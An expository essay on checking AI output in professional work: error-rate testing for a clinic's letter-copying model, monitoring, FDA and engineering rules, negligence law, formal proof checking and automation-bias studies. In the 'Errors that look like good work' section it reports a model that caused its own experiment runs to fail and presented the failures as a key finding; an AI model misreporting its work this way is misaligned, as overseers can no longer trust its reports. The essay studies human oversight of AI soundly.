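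The clinic could ask its vendor for a contract that fixes the version and requires several months' notice before withdrawal. It could also use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the learned numbers, and run it on the hospital's own computers, where no one outside can replace it. The best open-weight models are less capable than the best models overall, but copying a list from a letter may not need the best model.

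### Errors that look like good work

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's tasks and graded them against the standard it sets for employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average. One task was to run a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra allowed those models so little text that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up would have had no reason to doubt it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard in November either, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of model capability.

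Research is much more open-ended than copying from a letter, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks. They removed basic chart drawing from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step, after testing the model on it, and has kept the other jobs for itself.

Small errors are more likely than absurd ones. In 40 percent of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. The models expressed doubt in only a minority of their failures, 7 percent for OpenAI's, 14 percent for Google's and 39 percent for Anthropic's. The clinic should therefore expect a typical bad output to be a neat list of eight medicines with one wrong dose.

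A longer list also gives a model more chances to make an error. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on a test in which models answer questions about long professional documents and get credit only if they meet every criterion that experts wrote. The best model did so on 33.2 percent of tasks. With about 13 criteria for each document, a model that met each one 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass about a third of the tasks. Similarly, a model that copies each item in a letter correctly 99.9 percent of the time will make an error in 0.8 percent of eight-item letters, or 400 of the clinic's 50,000. A vendor could honestly advertise the 99.9 percent figure, so the clinic should count the letters that contain errors.

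Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, argued in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the newest models' weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. The results on easy questions suggest that models still make simple errors. But if Mollick is partly right, testers will find it harder to predict which cases a model is likely to get wrong. A random sample of letters helps because it doesn't depend on those predictions.

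### 3,000 letters without an error

Suppose the clinic fixes the model's version, instructions and settings. It draws 3,000 letters at random from its recent post, excluding any used to write the instructions. Two pharmacists read each letter and agree on a list before they see the model's. A letter counts as an error if the model's list breaks any of the clinic's rules. If they find no errors, how high could the error rate still be?

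Let p be the chance that the model makes an error in a letter. The chance that it gets a letter right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n letters right is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The clinic wants the value of p at which a clean test would be surprising, meaning that it would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

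When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n letters finds no errors, the clinic can say with 95 percent confidence, in the same sense as a lawyer estimating recall, that the error rate is below 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would find no errors. For 3,000 letters, the limit is 0.1 percent.

An error rate of 0.1 percent would mean 50 wrong records in a year of 50,000 letters. The true number may be far smaller, but the error-free test doesn't rule out nearly one a week. To bring the limit down to five a year, the pharmacists would need to test 30,000 letters without finding an error, which is more than half of the year's letters.

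The limit rises quickly if the test isn't clean.

| Errors found in 3,000 letters | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Upper limit on errors in 50,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 50 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 79 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 105 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 175 |

Even a good model can easily fail an error-free test. A model with a true error rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 letters without an error. If the clinic then tries other models until one passes, that model may have passed by luck. With ten models that each have an error rate of 0.1 percent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one makes no errors. The clinic should first choose its model and instructions using letters that are not in the test, and set the number of test letters and the pass mark before testing starts. To allow for one error and still claim a rate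 below 0.1 percent, it should plan on about 4,750 letters.

Whether 50 errors a year is acceptable depends on how many the clinic makes now. The clinic can also use the pharmacists' lists to check how often staff made mistakes when they copied the same letters by hand. If staff got 60 of the 3,000 wrong, the model would be much more accurate. If they got one wrong, the clinic couldn't tell whether the model or the staff did better.

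### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the test letters are a random sample of the letters the clinic will receive. This assumption fails when a new group of practices starts sending patients, or an existing one changes its letter template. It also fails if the clinic tests only the letters it has already digitised and later adds the handwritten ones.

It also assumes that errors are independent, so that each letter is a separate trial. Suppose the 3,000 letters came from 30 practices, 100 from each, and the model's errors depend mainly on how a practice lays out its letters. The test is then closer to 30 trials than 3,000. With 30 trials, 3/n is 10 percent, so up to about one in ten of the untested practices could still use a layout that confuses the model. This matters less if the clinic will only ever receive letters from those 30 practices. If it covers a region with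 hundreds of practices, it should test letters from as many of them as it can.

The model's errors may also be concentrated in the letters where they do the most harm, and the overall rate would not show this. If one letter in ten mentions a serious allergy, the test included about 300 such letters, which is enough to show only that the model misses the allergy in fewer than 1 percent of them. The clinic will receive 5,000 such letters a year, so all 50 of the possible errors could be missed allergies. To show that the model misses fewer than 0.1 percent of serious allergies, the pharmacists would need to test it on about 3,000 letters that mention one.

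The test depends on the pharmacists noticing errors. If they catch only 80 percent of them, finding none in 3,000 letters supports an upper limit on the error rate of 0.125 percent instead of 0.1, or about 62 errors a year. Having two people make the list before they see the model's answer should keep this difference modest.

The last assumption is that the clinic keeps using the system it tested. If it changes the model version, the wording of the instructions, the reasoning setting or the program that reads scans, it can no longer rely on the earlier test for the next letter. Retesting takes less work if the clinic keeps the 3,000 letters and the agreed lists. It can run a new version on them overnight, and the pharmacists need to check only the lists that differ. As in document review, though, the clinic needs fresh letters once somebody has rewritten the instructions to fix an error found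 with the old ones.

### Checking 300 letters a month

The clinic should keep sampling because its incoming letters will change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the pharmacists check 300 random letters a month out of about 4,170. If the error rate rises to 1 percent, the chance that all 300 contain no errors is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the pharmacists have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error.

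| True error rate | Wrong records in a month | Chance of finding at least one in 300 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 26% |
| 0.5% | 21 | 78% |
| 1% | 42 | 95% |

The check is good at finding large changes but not small ones. If the error rate doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the pharmacists would have less than an even chance of seeing any error that month. Even when they catch a rise to 1 percent, about 42 wrong records may already be in the system, and the clinic has to find and correct them.

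One error doesn't prove that anything has changed, because a model that just meets the limit of 0.1 percent will make at least one error in about a quarter of the monthly samples. The clinic needs a rule for responding to errors. It could correct the record and look into the cause after one error, and go back to manual copying after two in the same month. A model still at 0.1 percent would trigger the return to manual copying in about 4 percent of months, and a model at 1 percent would trigger it in about 80 percent.

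All these figures assume that the month's letters resemble one another. If a faulty update goes live on the 20th, only a third of a sample spread across the month will come from after the update. Weekly samples of 75 would reveal the fault sooner without extra checking.

### The FDA's seven steps

In January 2025 the FDA drafted a seven-step framework for deciding whether an AI model's output is credible enough for a particular use. It applies to companies that use a model to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, so it doesn't govern a clinic's records. It is still a draft. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page lists the January 2025 document, along with ten guiding principles that the agency developed with the European Medicines Agency and published a year later. The framework is still useful to the clinic because it adds the questions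 that determine how good the letter test's result has to be. Its first three steps closely follow VV 40, the standard for simulated implants.

| Step | At the clinic |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Which allergies and medicines should the record show before the patient's first appointment? |
| 2. Define the context of use | One fixed model copies them from typed letters. Nobody rereads the letter, but a nurse asks each patient about allergies |
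| 3. Assess the risk | A missed allergy can kill. The nurse's question reduces the model's influence |
| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | 3,000 random letters, two pharmacists, a written definition of an error and a pass mark |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Run the model once on each letter and compare the lists |
| 6. Document the results and any departures from the plan | Report, for example, that 40 letters were too faint for the pharmacists to read |
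| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | Accept it, restrict its use or reject it |

The nurse in the second row greatly reduces the risk of relying on the model. In one of the FDA's examples, a company wants a model to decide which participants in a drug trial can go home without a day of monitoring in hospital. The agency rates the model's influence as high because the model would decide alone, and the consequence of a wrong decision as high because the drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. Without the nurse, the clinic's model would be in a similar position. With her, an allergy the model misses goes unreported to the doctor only if the patient also forgets to mention it.

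The clinic would struggle most with the fourth step. The FDA expects a company to describe the model and its training data, but a clinic, like an audit firm, usually can't get that information from the vendor. Testing the model directly makes up for part of the gap. Training data matters partly because the test questions may have been in it, and the clinic can rule that out by testing on private letters that arrived after the developer finished the model. The clinic still wouldn't know which kinds of patient or letter were rare in the training data, which would help it decide where to look for errors.

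If the model proves inadequate at the seventh step, the FDA allows a company to bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test more rigorously, add controls against errors, narrow the context of use, or change or abandon the model. The clinic, for example, might use the model only for typed letters and have staff handle the handwritten ones. The FDA also expects companies to keep monitoring a model after accepting it, as the clinic would with its monthly sample.

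### Unforeseeable errors and negligence law

Suppose the clinic does all of this, and the model still leaves a penicillin allergy out of one patient's record. The nurse's question doesn't reveal the allergy, the doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient is badly hurt. Has anyone been negligent?

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, predicted that patients like her would regularly lose. Negligence law holds people responsible for harms they could have foreseen and taken reasonable steps to avoid, and Selbst argues that AI interferes with this in four ways. Users can't predict a model's errors or allow for them. They have limited attention and can't keep second-guessing a tool that is nearly always right. AI adds security weaknesses to decisions that used to involve no software. Its errors may also fall more heavily on some groups than on others. He thinks an error therefore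 stops being anybody's fault and becomes a statistical certainty built into the tool. Courts usually learn over time what careful use of a new technology looks like, but Selbst doubts they will manage this with AI unless legislation makes the tools easier to understand.

Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, adds that contract terms and the developer's distance from the injury make it harder for such a patient to recover damages from the developer instead.

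Several scholars think the law can cope. Abungu (2026) expects developers of autonomous AI agents that cause physical injury to argue that the harm was unforeseeable because the chain of events behind it was novel or obscure, and thinks courts that accepted this would put responsibility in the wrong place. The clinic's case supports this view, since nobody could say why the model skipped one line of one letter, but anyone could foresee that a tool for copying allergies might miss one. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, likewise argues for using existing doctrines, although companies often claim that they can't know how their algorithms reached a harmful decision. A commentary in Lawfare points out that courts applying negligence law can examine how carefully developers designed, tested and maintained a system, as well as whether users were careless with it.

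Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, suggests questions for a court deciding whether an AI system's behaviour was foreseeable, including whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm in that use and whether a human could override it. Rane also proposes a review before anyone puts a vetted model to a different use. In the clinic, that would stop a manager from extending the model from typed referral letters to discharge summaries based only on the original test.

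These replies are stronger against the claim about foreseeability than against the claim about compensation. A clinic can't foresee which letters the model will get wrong, but it can measure roughly how many with a test that takes a few hundred hours. A clinic that skips the test would find it hard to call the errors unpredictable. But a clinic that ran it properly has good evidence that it took care. A patient who sued that clinic would probably lose, as Selbst predicted, even though the clinic had accepted in advance that up to 50 letters a year might go wrong. Negligence law has always left some people uncompensated when a careful professional makes a mistake. With the clinic's model, everyone could see the likely number of mistakes beforehand, which is an argument for the clinic or its insurer to compensate those patients without asking them to prove fault.

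A patient at a clinic that never tested its model would have a stronger case on breach but could still lose on causation, because the clinic could argue that a test would have found no errors and that it would have gone on to use the model. If the model's true error rate was 0.02 percent, or ten letters a year, a test of 3,000 letters would have found no errors 55 percent of the time. The patient's lawyer would do better to look for an error that the test would probably have exposed, such as the model missing every allergy listed by a practice that puts them in the footer of its letters.

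## Checking a model's output instead of validating the model

A clinic that can't spare pharmacists for a test on 3,000 letters could instead have somebody check every record its untested model produces. Aircraft companies may likewise use an unqualified tool if they fully verify its output. American engineers have long signed for work that other people or programs prepared, so their rule for this kind of reliance is older than AI.

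### Responsible charge

A licensed engineer certifies a drawing by sealing it, and she may seal only work done under her responsible charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as being "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". She must make the engineering decisions herself or direct the people who make them. She may not seal a document that she only read after it was finished.

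The society's ethics board applied the rule to AI in Case 24-2, published as NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and prepare plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A had an AI program draft the report, then checked the key facts against journal articles. For the plans, Engineer A used an AI drafting tool that was new to the market and gave the result only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions, and the plans lacked safety features that local regulations required.

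| Question | The board's answer | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Was it ethical to draft the report with AI? | Partly | Engineer A was competent and checked the text thoroughly, but uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations |
| Was it ethical to produce the plans with AI after a high-level review? | The tool was acceptable, but Engineer A's use of it was unethical | Engineer A sealed the plans without keeping responsible charge of them |
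| Did Engineer A have to tell the client about the AI? | No, unless the contract required it | No universal guideline demands disclosure, though engineers should consider it when AI plays a significant role |

The third answer is hard to reconcile with the board's discussion, where it said AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the rule on giving credit. The board also left it unclear whether a thorough review of the finished plans would have been enough, since the definition of responsible charge seems to require more. It advised engineers to treat a model somewhat like an intern, by setting guidelines and constraints beforehand and challenging its output.

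The missing safety features support that advice. A reviewer can see a misaligned dimension on the sheet, but she notices a missing feature only if she already knows it should be there. An engineer who had listed the required features before starting the tool could have checked the plans against her list.

North Carolina's licensing board, the Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, went further in July 2025. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to control its input data, keep detailed records, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". They also advise against using AI on a project outside the engineer's existing competence.

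The engineer has to be able to reproduce the model's output, but she doesn't have to reproduce it every time. She could use conventional software to do it, because the board excludes only AI. But suppose a model searches 10,000 layouts for a steel frame and picks the cheapest. She can't repeat the search, though she can confirm with an ordinary program that the chosen frame is strong enough. A sensible board would accept that, provided she did not also certify that no cheaper frame exists.

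ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a study for American engineering companies, drew on interviews with 21 people, including clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. The lawyers and insurers said that liability comes from relying on output without proper review, not from the model's mistakes as such. The institute chose the interviewees, so their agreement doesn't measure opinion across the profession. The study also predicts that engineers will have a harder job as models improve, because the remaining errors will be subtle and the work containing them persuasive.

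### Review, recomputation and proof

Suppose the engineer with the short timber beam asks a language model to read the machine maker's documents and choose a beam that will sag less than 1.5 millimetres. The model recommends one that is 100 millimetres wide and 350 deep.

A professional can review a model's recommendation by reading its reasoning and judging whether it makes sense. This works for any kind of output, including advice that no program could test, but it depends on her knowledge and her attention that day.

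She can also recompute the sag. She enters the beam into an established program that counts shear as well as bending, and gets 1.34 millimetres. The program is unlikely to make the same arithmetical mistakes as the model, so its agreement is good evidence that the arithmetic is right. But suppose the documents give the machine's weight as four tonnes empty and five tonnes in operation, and the model used the first figure. The program's answer is then correct for the wrong load, and the sag under the right load is 1.68 millimetres, which is too much. To catch this, she has to take the load from the documents herself, because if the model writes the program's input file, the check will use the same wrong load.

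Formal checking is the strictest of the three. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, a mathematician writes a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. Bernhard Riemann hypothesised in 1859 that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and no paper. The proof itself was 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days.

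*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that two independently written kernels had accepted the whole proof, one in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code by then. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Mathematicians could therefore be sure of the result without validating Claude.

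They could be sure only because they also knew what the code proved. Number theorists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended.

People often get formal statements wrong at first. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October, according to the same paper. In January 2026 an AI system called Aristotle produced a checked proof for a problem posed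 by Paul Erdős, but it was unclear whether the proof settled the version Erdős meant, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). A second proof two days later fully resolved the problem.

A published argument can also differ from the code that is supposed to support it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes a preprint on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The preprint identifies an estimate that needs four additional derivatives in the written paper and five in the Lean version. It does not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the checked code does not verify that step.

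Even so, formal checking can find errors that readers miss. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) had gaps in two of its arguments that several AI reviewers failed to notice. The gaps emerged within a day when the author had GPT-5.6 Sol translate the paper into Lean, and the model repaired them.

| Check | What it is good at finding | What it leaves unchecked |
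|---|---|---|
| Review by a professional | Anything that looks wrong to someone who knows the field | Plausible errors, omissions, and whatever she is too tired to notice |
| Recomputation by an established program | Wrong arithmetic and wrong formulas | The inputs, and effects the program leaves out |
| Formal checking | Any gap in the argument | Whether the formal statement is the question people meant to ask |

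Few professional questions are stated as precisely as the Riemann hypothesis, whose exact statement experts had agreed on before anyone had a proof. Parts of some jobs come close. For example, a software team could have a model write code together with a proof that the code meets its specification. But nobody could write a formal statement of what makes a report on a contaminant correct, or of which plan suits a client, so a person has to review the answer.

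### Do professionals notice wrong advice?

Researchers test reviewers by giving them advice that contains deliberate errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

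Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3 percent. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 and 76.1 percent of cases respectively. If the gap of about 14 points in correct diagnoses came entirely from the three altered cases, it was about 29 points in those cases. About 70 percent of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

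The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the misled doctors would have done better alone. A tool that is wrong in half of all cases is also unusual. But the doctors were misled even though they knew about AI errors and could ignore the advice.

Wrong suggestions can mislead experienced specialists too. Sánchez describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong.

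*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tests whether people defer to machines in particular, using an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw an exercise with its five answers already marked right or wrong and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, then gave their own grade. Some teachers were told that the 5 came from a colleague, and others that it came from an AI grader. In one version four answers were right, so a fair grade was 8.

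Teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the harsh 5 ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought an AI had proposed it. The researchers estimated by regression that the AI label added 0.30 points, or 22 percent, to the error. The label made no significant difference when the proposed grade was too generous. Most of the uncorrected error had nothing to do with AI, because teachers left much of a three-point mistake in place even when they believed a human had made it and only had to count the correct answers. This counts against review in general.

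Other evidence is more encouraging. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, though they made less effort when the AI was confident. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help looked no different from notes by doctors who didn't. The researchers took this as evidence that doctors were not copying, but they planted no errors, so the trial can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

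Reviewing a model's advice may add little even when the advice is good. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors using AI diagnosed better than doctors using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

Better presentation has not solved the problem so far either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new display for checking the work of AI agents, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

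### A better tool and a less watchful reviewer

Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 items and a reviewer catches 80 percent of them. Her firm then buys a tool that makes only 10, and she becomes less watchful because she rarely finds an error.

| | Older tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 items | 50 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 4 |
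| Errors left in the finished work | 10 | 6 |

The tool makes a fifth as many errors as before, but the finished work still has more than half as many. A smaller improvement in the tool could leave more errors in the finished work than before. If the new tool made 25 errors and she caught 40 percent, 15 would remain. She would have to catch 60 percent to match the 10 that remained before.

These catch rates are invented, but people behaved this way in a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, first circulated in 2022. He gave 181 professional recruiters 44 résumés each and told them how good their AI assistant was. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, recruiters whose AI was about 75 percent accurate outperformed those whose AI was about 85 percent accurate. The recruiters with the less accurate AI spent longer on each application and learned where the AI went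 wrong.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at Wharton, argue that as a tool improves, employers would have to pay reviewers more to stay vigilant, because the reviewers work just as hard to find fewer errors. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes their result in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Reviewers may also miss errors when they are trying to stay vigilant. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often.

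### When a check is worth its cost

Checking 1,000 items at five minutes each takes 83 hours. That is about two hours for each error caught with the older tool and about 21 hours with the better one. Once errors are rare enough, it is reasonable to stop checking every item.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out where. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find if it is there, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to clean up if it gets out. Catching it then saves 600 − 10 = 590 minutes. If a share q of the drafts contain an error, the first minute of checking has about a q/5 chance of finding one. That minute is worth spending only if

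(q/5) × 590 > 1, so q > 5/590 ≈ 0.85%

Below an error rate of 0.85 percent, checking takes more time than it saves. Above that rate, a reviewer should check until the chance that an error remains falls to 0.85 percent. In Lijo's model, she would spend about nine minutes on each item from the older tool and less than one minute on each item from the better tool, leaving eight or nine errors per 1,000 items with either. A reviewer who checks less when the tool improves may therefore be acting sensibly, and the better tool's benefit is the time it saves her.

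This holds only if she counts all the consequences of an error, including those for other people. If cleaning up takes 1,000 hours instead of ten, the threshold drops to about one error in 12,000 drafts. For a missed penicillin allergy it would be lower still. She also has to know the error rate. To establish that it is below 0.85 percent, she would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors, by the same reasoning as the clinic's test.

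Overestimating a tool's accuracy can lead a reviewer to check too little and miss errors. Lijo had an AI reviewer check figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafter made errors one-tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. He tested only one AI model and no people, but the result is a warning to firms that plan to have one model review another.

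Checking can use up most of the time a tool saves. OpenAI announced in 2025 that the best models could do the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. As Lijo notes, the speedup for GPT-5 was only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert had reviewed every output and redone the failures. Newer models fail less often, but if review takes as long, even a perfect model could be only 3.6 times faster than the expert.

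How much work people save by checking a model's output instead of producing it themselves depends on the task. It took 167 years to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and one program checked it in half an hour. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes. But a pharmacist who checks the clinic's list of allergies has to read the letter and in effect make the list herself, so the model saves her little more than the typing. Checking a summary is similar, because nobody can tell what it leaves out without reading the original. People are probably most tempted to skip the check in these cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

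### Is a duty to check everything realistic?

Licensing boards have a good argument for holding an engineer responsible for everything she seals. The client knows who is accountable, and the engineer can refuse to sign. If engineers could blame the model, some would stop checking its output.

But engineers who have a duty to check the output may not have time to do it. If a firm's model drafts 40 calculations a day and each takes 20 minutes to check properly, one engineer would need more than 13 hours a day to check them all. She will skim, and her seal will look the same as if she had checked each one properly. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked AI output less when they were rushed or thought the stakes were low, and some did not notice at the time that they had stopped paying attention.

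If she is required to check everything, she is the obvious person to blame when one of those calculations fails, even though the firm decided how many she would receive. The Panama court assigned blame in much the same way when it convicted physicists whose employer had never required the missing check. Negligence law is less strict in principle, since she would have to catch only the errors a competent engineer would have caught. If competent reviewers routinely miss one error in five, missing one does not prove she was careless. The client might then recover nothing from her and would need a claim against the firm for the workload it gave her.

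Firms could find out whether their reviewers have enough time by copying the researchers' method. A manager could plant 50 known errors among a month's drafts, count how many the reviewer catches, and remove the rest before anything goes out. If the reviewer catches 20, the firm should cut her workload or stop counting her signature as a check.

The firm could also have the reviewer check fewer items more carefully. Agarwal and colleagues study policies in which the AI decides some cases alone and people handle the others. Suppose the better tool marked 100 of its 1,000 items as doubtful, and those included eight of its ten errors. A reviewer who checked only the marked items and caught 80 percent of the errors among them would leave between three and four errors in total, compared with six when she skimmed everything. But Google's researchers found that models expressed doubt in at most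 39 percent of their failures on easy questions. If the marked items included only four of the ten errors, about seven would remain, and skimming would have been slightly better. The firm would do better to choose items by the harm an error could cause, or by the kinds of task on which its own tests have found the model weak.
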